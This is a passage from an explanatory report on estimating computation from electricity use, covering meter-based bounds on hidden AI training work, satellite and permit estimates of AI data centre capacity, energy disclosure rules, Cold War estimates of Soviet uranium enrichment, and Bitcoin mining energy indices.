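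A test on real hardware confirmed that at least 0.41 of a machine's capacity can stay hidden. With only a meter and a confirmed declaration, the worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

### What the verifier can add

To reduce β, the verifier has to narrow the range for declared work, show that hidden work must use more energy, or narrow the range for overhead. Kimpson and colleagues consider these in turn, and each step in the table keeps the conditions of the steps above it. The last column shows roughly how soon the hidden work that the readings can't rule out would reach 10^24 operations on a hypothetical 10,000 A100s, each with its own meter. That is the limit for a training run in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

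| What the verifier knows or assumes | What changes | β | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading, plus the declared work and its format | – | 1.16 | 3 days |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | Width of the declared range falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 11 days |
| Hidden work is realistic AI computation | Lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 52 days |
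| The chip was never cold and empty | Overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 63 days |

If the verifier re-runs the declared job with the same data on its own chips, it can measure how much energy the job uses instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Some uncertainty remains because the two sets of chips aren't identical. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ, which is slightly more than they found between A100s. They suggest the difference might be 0.2 pJ if the verifier had to use another manufacturer's chips, which would give a β of about 0.54.

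This step works only if the verifier also knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the job, because clock speed changes the energy per operation. No verifier can know this today. Kimpson and colleagues describe three possible ways to learn it: the chip could provide a trustworthy record of its own clock, the site could lock its clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock from the chip's radio emissions. Without one of these, β stays at about 1, and re-running the work adds almost nothing to what confirming the format already achieved. Kimpson's later paper says that re-running declared work tightens the bound sharply, but this is true only if the verifier knows the clock speed.

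The two lower figures depend on the same condition, so they are out of reach for now as well.

**Assuming realistic hidden work.** The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which has no practical use. The language-model layer that Kimpson and colleagues ran on real text gives a more realistic figure of 2.53 pJ. Using it cuts β by almost 80%, and only re-running the work cuts it more.

It is also the weakest step, because the verifier never observes the hidden work and has to assume what kind of work it was. Kimpson and colleagues say that 2.53 pJ isn't a minimum for all useful computation. Their large FP16 multiplications took no more than 2.19 pJ per operation even with the most demanding data, so a hidden job made up mostly of them could well use less energy per operation than the layer they measured. At 1 pJ per hidden operation, the bound would be 0.18 instead of 0.071.

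A milder assumption is that the hidden work uses FP16, since INT8 isn't a practical format for training a leading model from scratch. This gives 0.66 with the meter and confirmed declaration, or 0.23 after re-running the declared work. The FP16 assumption can't be combined with the 2.53 pJ assumption, because both change how much energy the hidden work is assumed to use. It is also harder to defend on newer chips, because DeepSeek and Meta have used FP8 in training.

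The lowest overhead measured, 62.9 watts of idle power, came from a cold chip that no program had started to use. A chip that is busy throughout the period, with its data in memory, can't be in that state. Leaving out the cold readings raises the minimum to 73.4 watts and reduces β from 0.071 to 0.059. This condition is reasonable, but it matters little at the top of the table, where it would lower β only from 1.16 to 1.12.

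By the last step, overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. If a trusted sensor at the site could measure overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030. Filler work would raise β. If the verifier had to accept that an A100 might draw anything from 60 to 360 watts without doing any declared work, the overhead uncertainty would be 300 watts, and the same formula would give a β of 1.94, almost the chip's entire INT8 capacity.

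Even the best figure in the table would be too loose for a strict treaty. Over a year, about 1,700 A100s could reach 10^24 hidden operations at a β of 0.059, and fewer than 90 could do it at 1.16. These figures are limits on what the readings can rule out, and an actual hidden training run would be less efficient. Still, these figures support Baker and colleagues' judgement that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. The group expects the sensors to suit such agreements best in their early years, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls over time.

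### How far the figures apply

All the measurements come from one chip model, running one version of NVIDIA's driver in one computing cluster. The formula should work for other chips, but the values of β won't carry over. On NVIDIA's Rubin, for example, peak speed is more than four times as high in FP8 as in BF16, so the capacity limit would be much looser than on the A100. The energy limit might be tighter or looser, depending on energy use that Kimpson and colleagues haven't measured.

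The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ also assumes a nearly constant clock speed, which an operator could vary deliberately. That would widen the range for declared work and might reduce the energy needed for hidden work, so the true bound could be higher than 1.16. It could also be lower, because the formula assumes that declared work, overhead and hidden work can all use their minimum energy at the same time, and perhaps no real schedule can achieve this.

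The A100's own energy counter was adequate for a laboratory calibration, but a verifier would use an external meter, which would also count the energy used by power conversion, fans and perhaps cooling, widening the overhead range. In the four-GPU server that Kocher and colleagues metered, the power drawn by everything except the GPUs, processors and memory rose by 158 watts between idling and a stress test, or about 40 watts per GPU. Adding 40 watts to the A100's overhead uncertainty would raise the worst case only from 1.16 to 1.28, but it would nearly double the lowest figure, from 0.059 to 0.11. The tightest bounds therefore need meters very close to the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that small margins of error might require a sensor for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

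The formula uses only total energy, so it ignores when the power was drawn. Chips can't change their power or clock speed arbitrarily, and an operator may have committed to a schedule. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier who modelled these constraints could probably get a tighter bound from the same meter.

Finally, Baker and colleagues offer no version of the bound for a whole facility, where many chips share power and cooling and the operator decides how to spread the declared work among them. They give the example of two imaginary servers. In a given time, the first could perform 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could perform 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could account for both servers by declaring 100 operations of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, when the first had really performed 200 of B and the second 200 of A. Baker and colleagues suggest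 accepting only declarations in which each job ran on hardware that suits it, or nearly does. Honest operators would have reason to work that way anyway.

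## Estimating a site's compute from public records and from outside

Every calculation so far starts from a meter at the site. Someone who can't install one can still estimate the site's power capacity, because a large AI data centre usually needs permits for its generators and has cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite images. The estimate is in megawatts and doesn't measure the energy used, so it gives only an upper limit on how much computation the chips could have done in a given period.

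### Permits, grid filings and images

Developers must apply for large grid connections, and some grid operators publish the new loads they expect. These filings show what a developer hopes to build. According to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026), the US Department of Energy told federal regulators in October 2026 that it would help to track whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or cancelled.

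Air permits often contain more detail. Most data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and American operators normally need a permit for the pollution. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its database of large AI data centres, their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand. But some sites, including a growing share of the largest, have much less backup.

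An analyst shouldn't add the diesel capacity to the grid connection. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that American sites emitting more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face much stricter permit rules, and that a gigawatt site's diesel generators could reach that limit within hours. Gas turbines do count towards a site's supply, because they can run all year. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, permit documents show 360 megawatts of on-site turbines, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centre projects.

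Satellite images show what the developer has built. A rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre without AI chips. Liquid carries the heat out of the rack, and the building releases it through cooling towers, which evaporate water, or air-cooled chillers, which blow air over refrigerant coils. Both have fans that an analyst can count from above. Rows of generators and a nearby substation help distinguish the site from a warehouse.

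The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says satellite images need a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel for most features and finer than 30 centimetres for the small fans on chillers. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show fans, but they show when a developer clears land or puts a roof on a building.

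Some cooling equipment is not visible from outside. Water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors, and Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious outdoor fans, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as racks use more power.

Epoch AI sometimes also uses video and thermal images from drones to identify equipment and tell when a site has started working, but not to measure megawatts. A thermal image shows how hot a surface is, but the heat leaving a chiller also depends on how much air its fans move, and a cooling tower sheds most of its heat as water vapour.

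### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and satellite images. It then works from the cooling equipment to the chips:

1. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these into a cooling capacity per unit.
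2. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", since the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. This gives the IT power, meaning the most that the computing equipment can draw.
3. Multiply the IT power by a peak PUE to get the power of the whole site. The default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, a little above typical yearly averages to allow for hot days.
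4. Infer the type of chip from who owns the chips at the site and which chips that company was buying about three months before the building opened.
5. Divide the IT power by the rated power of one chip and by an allowance for everything else in the server and the network. For NVIDIA's GB200 systems the allowance is 1.74, so about 57% of the IT power reaches the chips, which is within the range implied by Meta's plans.
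6. Multiply the number of chips by their peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, and divide by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. This gives H100-equivalents.

When Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it can run the calculation backwards to check the power estimate. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 megawatts of IT power per building. Each GPU in a GB200 system draws up to 1,200 watts, so step 5 gives about 49,300 GPUs per building, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI expected in the first one.

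The cooling estimate is less certain. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have been closer than that. They were almost exact in two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure where it had only some other figure to check against. Further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

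These checks aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference data. The model's estimates are also badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. For example, Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

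Even an accurate figure for cooling capacity can lead to an overestimate of IT power. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power per building, so assuming that the computers used all of that cooling would overestimate their power by a factor of more than two. Spare towers for breakdowns and hot weather may account for some of the gap.

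Epoch AI looks for several sources on each site. At Abilene it found six, which put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case because the chips are Chinese and few official records are available. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated the campus's computing capacity.

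The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling at all, so these buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones have dense rows of cooling equipment. The rest of the calculation, including some figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, runs as follows:

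1. The cooling model gives 286 megawatts of IT power for the four buildings.
2. Reports put the share of racks in use in the area at about 76%, which reduces the total to 216 megawatts.
3. One building wasn't operating yet. Leaving it out gives 170 megawatts.
4. Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay before installation, suggest that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That is about 1,500 watts per chip, close to the 1,456 watts that SemiAnalysis's figures imply for a 910C and its share of the surrounding system.
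5. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of an H100. With the older chips included, the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper end is nearly four times the lower. This range is much wider than the usual error in IT power because the type of chip, the share of racks in use and the delay before installation are also uncertain. As a rough check, Cottier and Bye compared the estimate with Huawei's production. The site would have used about 11% of the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which they consider plausible.

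The type of chip matters as much as the power. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while Abilene needs about 0.8. An analyst who applied Abilene's ratio to Horinger's 170 megawatts would estimate 210,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the interval.

### Why capacity is a ceiling

If all of Horinger's chips trained a single model for 90 days at 35% of their peak BF16 speed, they would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. The confidence interval is 1.0 to 3.8 × 10^26, so the site could probably reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws within three months. But the chips could have spent those months serving users instead, with the same fans running.

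Images offer some evidence that a building is operating. Cottier and Bye found condensed vapour above a cooling tower in one picture and coloured "ghosts" around fans in others. The ghosts appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade is in a different place in each colour. Parked cars and the absence of cranes also suggest that a building is in use. None of these signs shows whether the chips inside are running at 30% or 90% capacity.

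The load factor, the ratio of average to peak power, would narrow the estimate, but measuring it requires a meter. Even a busy site tends to draw less than its rated power, as in Vercellino and colleagues' simulation.

Analysts can also get the opening date wrong. Epoch AI estimated that the third and fourth buildings at Abilene were operating by May 23, 2026, which would have doubled the site's capacity to 412 megawatts. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites the site's developer, Crusoe, as saying they still weren't online in June, although their building permits had listed a March completion date. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, so the error lasted months at most. Even so, a compute estimate for June based on Epoch AI's date would have been up to twice the true ceiling.

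An estimated ceiling can also be too low. If the true IT power is 1.4 times the estimate, the site could do 40% more computation than the analyst thinks possible, and cooling equipment hidden indoors could make the error larger.

Satellite images also can't show whose work the chips are doing. AI developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, often under secret terms, so even a perfect estimate for a building may not reveal which developer used it. In its study, the Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 argument by AI computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that analysts can't easily determine the type, number or power consumption of chips from satellite images. The Federation accepts that GPUs can't be seen from orbit, but defends images as an independent check on construction claims and a basis for broad capacity estimates. Epoch AI's method is consistent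 with both views because it relies on ownership and sales data to identify the chips.

Estimating the total across sites is harder than estimating one site. Epoch AI lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and says that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. It estimates that the listed sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity, including sites without AI chips, differ by a factor of 15. Its own count of more than 1,000 facilities comes to over 24 gigawatts.

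### What operators must disclose

Operators know how much electricity they use, and laws increasingly require them to report it. But as of early December 2026, the main rules in the European Union and the United States would do little to help an outsider estimate training compute.

| Rule | What it covers | Who receives the figures | Separates training from inference? | Site figures public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
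| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power | National authorities and an EU database | No | The database shows only totals |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Partly, since it asks for each model's energy | No |
| US Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data centres with at least 1 MW of IT capacity | The US Energy Information Administration | No sign of it so far | No, only totals |

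The 2023 European directive requires yearly figures for a site's total energy use and the energy used by its IT equipment. With those two numbers, a verifier could calculate the site's PUE for the year instead of assuming one. Operators must also publish this information themselves, but they may withhold business secrets. The EU database gives totals for each country and for the Union, but the figures for individual sites are confidential. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

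The EU's AI Act comes closest to requesting the data a verifier needs. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and the EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form that asks for training energy in megawatt-hours. This figure covers one model, so it may not match the meter reading at any single site. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may also estimate it from the computing resources used. A regulator who converted that estimate back into operations would only recover the developer's claim about compute.

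The United States has no comprehensive figures on data centre energy use yet. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes a yearly survey that the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed on November 27. The agency expects about 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027. It ran voluntary pilots in 2026 in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area, where it identified 196 companies operating data centres. The pilots covered electricity consumption, server metrics and cooling. In its notice for the national survey, the agency doesn't list the questions or say whether answering will be mandatory.

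A federal confidentiality law would restrict the survey's answers to statistical use, so a regulator couldn't use a site's answers to enforce a compute threshold.

Other American measures work through the utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal that requires utilities to report customers using 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The register applies in PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States. A bipartisan bill on affordability and jobs (BAAJA) would have the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its yearly survey of utilities. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed the bill on December 1 but does not say whether the President has signed it. Neither measure appears to require utilities or sites to report what the computers are used for.

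The reporting thresholds are also high compared with the compute limits in some draft treaties. At roughly 1 kilowatt per H100 and 35% of peak BF16 speed, a site just under each threshold could perform the following work:

| Reporting threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Operations in 67 days |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kW (EU directive) | 500 | 10^24 |
| 1 MW (proposed US survey) | 1,000 | 2 × 10^24 |
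| 50 MW (US large-load register) | 50,000 | 10^26 |

An operator could therefore reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in just over two months, or sooner with newer chips, without crossing any of these reporting thresholds.

### How American analysts estimated Soviet uranium enrichment

Disclosure rules don't help when a government conceals its own facilities. American intelligence faced that problem in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was enriching uranium for nuclear weapons in closed cities that didn't appear on maps. The plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly, and their output was proportional to the electricity they consumed.

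*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how Charles Reeves, Lowenhaupt's colleague at the CIA, used a magazine photograph to estimate electricity use in the Urals. Reeves, who had previously managed power flows for the Boston area, found the photograph in August 1958. It showed the control room for the Urals power grid, with a diagram of the network on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters.

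Reeves identified one power station by the unusual layout of its transmission lines, which he recognised from a Soviet trade journal, and worked outwards from there. He drew on more than 100 Soviet publications, reports from returned prisoners of war and photographs taken from balloons. According to one book, a 102-mile power line ran from a northern power station "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of an enrichment plant.

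In April 1959 Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the equivalent American plant at Oak Ridge used. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site in July, and analysts concluded from the electrical equipment in the photographs that his estimate was only about 10% too high. The photographs were good evidence, but the analysts were still estimating the power supply rather than measuring it.

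*Mission to Birch Woods*, another account of the period, describes the hope that such photographs would reveal the electricity and cooling water a plant used. Working this out took specialists months, partly because the Soviet plants didn't follow American designs.

The enrichment estimate also depended on the plant using diffusion. Gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it, need roughly one-fiftieth as much electricity for the same output. A centrifuge plant could match a 1,000-megawatt diffusion plant with about 20 megawatts, no more than a large factory might use. The Soviet Union began operating centrifuges on an industrial scale at Verkh Neyvinsk in the 1960s. After that, a small power supply no longer implied a small output of enriched uranium.

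## Relating electricity to cryptocurrency mining activity

Analysts of Soviet enrichment knew roughly how much power a plant used and tried to work out its output. With Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, the problem is reversed. Anyone can estimate how much computation the network performs, but analysts must infer its electricity use because nobody meters all the machines.

### Hash rate and machine efficiency

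Bitcoin records transactions in a chain of blocks. To add a block, a computer combines the block's data with a number called a nonce and puts the result through a fixed function, SHA-256. If the output isn't small enough, the computer changes the nonce and tries again. Each attempt is called a hash, and the search is called mining. The first miner to succeed earns new bitcoins and transaction fees. A valid block is evidence that somebody did a lot of computation, which is why the system is known as proof of work.

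The hash rate is the number of attempts per second, usually in terahashes (TH, 10^12) or exahashes (EH, 10^18). Every 2,016 blocks, the network adjusts a public number called the difficulty so that a new block appears about every 10 minutes. Finding one takes difficulty × 2^32 attempts on average, so:

hash rate = difficulty × 2^32 ÷ 600 seconds

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion on November 27, which implies a hashrate of about 1,040 EH per second. Luck affects how quickly miners find blocks, so a hashrate estimate from one day's 144 blocks has a typical error of about 8%, compared with about 3% for a week's blocks.

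Miners now use ASICs, chips designed only for mining. Their efficiency is measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), and lower is better. It has improved with newer models from Bitmain, the leading manufacturer. Glassnode, a data firm, lists the S19 XP Hyd of 2022 at 20.8 J/TH, the S21 XP of 2024 at 13.5 and the S23 Hyd of January 2026 at 9.5.

Multiplying the hash rate by the average efficiency gives the power. A network performing 1,000 EH (10^9 TH) per second at an average of 17 J/TH draws 17 gigawatts, or about 150 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Adding 10% for cooling and other overhead raises that to about 164 TWh. Since the hash rate is known to within a few per cent, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the efficiency figure.

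### The Cambridge index

The best-known estimate is the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance launched in 2019. Nobody knows which machines miners are running, so the centre assumes that they run only those that earn more than their electricity costs. According to the centre's *Methodology*, the least efficient machine worth running is given by:

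highest J/TH = revenue per terahash ÷ price of electricity per joule

The centre assumes a price of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour worldwide. It averages the threshold over 14 days, because miners don't switch off a machine the moment it becomes unprofitable.

For example, miners currently earn 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or about 450 a day. These are worth $29 million at $65,000 each, roughly the price in November 2026. A network running at 1,000 EH per second performs 8.6 × 10^13 TH a day, so the threshold is about 24 J/TH and all three Bitmain machines would be profitable. If the price halved and the hash rate stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 12 J/TH and only the S23 Hyd would remain profitable. Miners respond roughly this way in practice. CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026) attributes that fall to miners switching off hardware as the price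 slid.

The centre then makes three estimates. The power figures below are for the end of January 2024, as reported in EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024).

| Estimate | Machines assumed to be running | PUE | Power | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Only the most efficient model available | 1.01 | 9.1 GW | 80 TWh |
| Best estimate | A weighted mix of profitable models | 1.10 | 19.0 GW | 170 TWh |
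| Upper bound | Only the least efficient model that is still profitable | 1.20 | 44.0 GW | 390 TWh |

The upper bound is nearly five times the lower one, although both use the same hash rate. The centre calls both scenarios purely hypothetical. Even the lower bound isn't a strict minimum, since a manufacturer might mine with better machines that it hasn't released.

An older method assumes that miners spend a fixed share of their revenue on electricity, regardless of which machines they use. Marc Bevand, whose work the Cambridge index builds on, criticised one such index on mrb's blog. The index assumed a share of 60%, but he found lifetime averages between 6.3% and 38.6% for real machines. In January 2018, the index's estimate was 40 TWh a year, while Bevand's best estimate was 18 TWh.

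### The 2023 revision

Until August 2023, the Cambridge centre's best estimate gave every profitable model of mining machine less than five years old an equal share of the hash rate. This worked well when profits were low, because old machines dropped out. When the price of bitcoin rose sharply, they all came back into the calculation. For December 2017, the method implied that most of the machines in use were Antminer S1s and S3s, which Bitmain had released in 2013 and 2014.

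*Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) describes how the centre tested the assumption against trade and sales records. Customs data gave the weight of mining equipment imported into the United States in the year to March 2023. Converting that weight into hash rate and scaling it up to the world gave an estimate of 147 EH per second of new capacity, close to the network's actual growth of 131 EH per second. New machines could therefore explain all the growth. Sales by Canaan, another manufacturer, also suggested that miners were using newer machines than the old model assumed. Machines less than three years old made up over three-quarters of the hash rate Canaan had sold by the end of 2021, but only 59% of the hash rate in the old model. However, Canaan had less than a fifth of the market, and some of the machines it had sold may not have been running.

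The revised model gives a machine full weight in its first year and 0.2 less in each later year, reaching zero after five years. It also allows two months for delivery and installation. If only the three Bitmain machines existed, their weights in late November 2026 would be 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Their weighted average would be 13.0 J/TH, compared with 14.6 if they counted equally.

The centre revised its estimate for 2021 from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh and its estimate for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. The old 2021 figure was 17% higher than the revised one, entirely because the centre had assumed a different mix of machines.

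By the end of 2024, the estimate had risen to 183 TWh a year, with a hash rate of 796 EH per second and energy use of 23.7 J/TH, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The last addition to the machine list in the centre's *Change Log* was in February 2025. If the centre has added no machines since, the list lacks the S23 Hyd, and the current estimates are probably too high.

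### Checking the machine mix

Each block contains its winning nonce, which is a clue to the machine that found it. Winning nonces are spread unevenly over the possible range, whereas trying nonces at random would spread them evenly. Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* links changes in the pattern to the arrival of new hardware, which suggests that different machines search in different orders.

As a simplified example, suppose one mining machine model searches the whole nonce range evenly and another never tries the top quarter. If 15% of winning nonces fall in that quarter instead of 25%, the first model must have 60% of the hash rate and the second 40%. Coin Metrics' *The Signal & The Nonce* (2023) used nonce patterns from bought or leased machines to estimate the share of every major model.

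CryptoRank's *New Study Highlights Bitmain’s S19 Mining Rigs Dominate Bitcoin Network’s Hashrate* gives the resulting power draw as 13.4 gigawatts in May 2023, about 16% below the Cambridge figure of 15.9. Three months later, Cambridge revised its estimate for 2023 down by 7%, which would close a little under half of the gap. Nonce analysis also contradicts the old Cambridge model's results for 2017. Coin Metrics found that the Antminer S9, released in 2016, produced nearly 80% of the hash rate at the 2017 price peak.

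Estimates from nonce analysis can also be inaccurate. The Cambridge centre added Coin Metrics' shares for two old models to its index in July 2021 but removed them in May 2022 because they seemed increasingly to overstate how many of those machines were still running. A machine's model also doesn't fully determine its efficiency, since miners can change the clock speed and voltage. The 2025 Cambridge report found that manufacturers' own control software accounted for only 44% of use, and many of the alternatives are designed to make these adjustments.

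The same report also took a more direct approach, surveying 49 mining companies with 48% of the network's hash rate in June 2024. Their machines averaged 28.2 J/TH, weighted by hash rate, compared with the 25.3 J/TH assumed in the index. Yet the survey implied a total of 138.2 TWh a year, close to the index's 137.4 TWh, and the report treats this agreement as grounds for confidence in both.

The survey and the index agree partly by coincidence. The survey total is hash rate multiplied by machine efficiency, while the index adds 10% for overhead. Adding the same 10% to the survey would give 152 TWh, about 11% above the index. The survey's sample was also drawn heavily from the United States, and the other half of the network may not have used similar machines. Still, a difference of 11% is small compared with the gap between the index's upper and lower bounds.

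A figure of about 138 TWh was still in use in September 2026, when van Rooyen wrote in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* (2026) that Bitcoin's consumption had barely changed in years and that AI's now matched it. The hash rate, however, rose from 559 EH per second in June 2024 to about 868 by late July 2026 (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bitcoin mining capitulation*, 2026) and nearly 1,100 by late October (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second*, 2026). For total consumption to be unchanged, the average machine would have to use between 14 and 18 J/TH. That is plausible given the newer models, but the 138 TWh figure could also be two years old.

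### From electricity to mining activity

A regulator who meters a mine's electricity can estimate its hash rate. If a site draws 100 megawatts with a PUE of 1.10 and its machines average 17 J/TH, it performs about 5.3 EH per second. A regulator who does not know which machines the site uses could assume anything from 9.5 to 24 J/TH, and the estimate would range from 9.6 down to 3.8 EH per second.

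The site's earnings can be used to check its estimated hash rate. With 5.3 of the network's 1,000 EH per second, the site should find about 280 blocks a year, give or take 6% due to chance. Most miners join pools, which combine their hash rate and share the rewards, so a pool's records would give a faster and more precise check.

In February 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that mining used 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity. It didn't have meter readings from most mines, so it took the Cambridge index's range for worldwide mining in 2023, 67 to 240 TWh, and multiplied it by 38%, the American share of mining. This gave 25 to 91 TWh, out of a national total of 3,900 TWh. The width of the range comes entirely from the Cambridge bounds. The 38% figure dated from January 2022, and the EIA had to assume that it hadn't changed.

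As a check, the agency searched company reports, news articles and trade publications for individual mines. It found 137 and established the maximum power of 101, which totaled 10,275 megawatts. Running at 80% of capacity, those 101 mines would use about 70 TWh a year, or 1.8% of national consumption. The agency approximated the 80% figure using information from a few sites, and the total excludes the other 36 mines and any it didn't find.

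The EIA noted that 70 TWh was near the high end of its first estimate. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, because mining grew quickly. The Cambridge best estimate for the end of January 2024 was 170 TWh a year, and 38% of that is about 65 TWh, close to the total from individual mines.

To get better figures, the EIA launched a mandatory monthly survey of miners under an emergency procedure, due to run from February to July 2024. Mining companies sued and the survey stopped, according to *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group. The EIA planned to seek public comment on a replacement. Its current proposal for a national data centre survey comes nearly three years later. In the meantime, officials had no complete list of mines, let alone of illegal ones.

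### Why AI is harder to measure

Both problems multiply or divide by a conversion factor, but the factor is much better behaved in mining.

| | Bitcoin mining | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | One fixed function | Many kinds, in several number formats |
| Chips | ASICs that can do nothing else | General chips that also run inference and other work |
| Effect of the data on energy | Probably negligible, since hashing scrambles its inputs | Nearly a factor of two on an A100 |
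| Public total | Hash rate, to within about 3% over a week | None |
| Main unknown | Which machines are running, and at what settings | Which chips are running, what they are doing and how efficiently |

Identifying the hardware at a mine is nearly enough to estimate its activity from electricity use. An inspector who finds only S21 XPs can use 13.5 J/TH, adjusted for clock speed and cooling. Identifying the hardware at an AI site leaves much more uncertainty. Among four large language models trained on essentially the same chip, the conversion factor varied about 1.5-fold, even though the developers had nothing to hide. The operator of an AI chip can also switch to a number format that takes less energy per operation, an option miners lack because they can't substitute a hash that takes less energy.

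The profitability rule doesn't work for AI chips either. Electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, so its price determines which machines are worth running. An H100 that draws 1 kilowatt uses five cents' worth of electricity an hour at the price Cambridge assumes. A developer is unlikely to switch it off to save that amount, so an analyst can't use electricity prices to rule out the use of older AI chips.

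Both kinds of hardware have improved rapidly. From the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, Bitcoin's hash rate grew by 455% and its estimated electricity use by 111%, so hashes per joule rose by about 27% a year. This rate is close to the lower of Epoch AI's two estimates for AI chips.

The network's public total hash rate is most useful when some miners conceal their activity. If every government metered its mines and the resulting estimates added up to 900 EH per second while the network ran at 1,000, it would be clear that about a tenth of the activity was missing. Its location would remain unknown, because the blockchain doesn't record where miners are. AI training has no public total, so nobody would know whether a similar gap existed. A finished model isn't proof of how many operations were used to train it, and its developer can keep the model secret. The closest substitute for a public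 total is a count of chips sold, which gives only an upper limit on the computation.

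## Finding illicit mines by their power use

Officials searching for illicit mines should look for different evidence depending on whether the miner pays for electricity. Some miners pay but break a mining ban or use a cheap tariff meant for homes, and their meters show unusually high consumption. Others steal power by wiring around the meter. Their meter readings may look normal, but the utility supplies electricity that it never bills.

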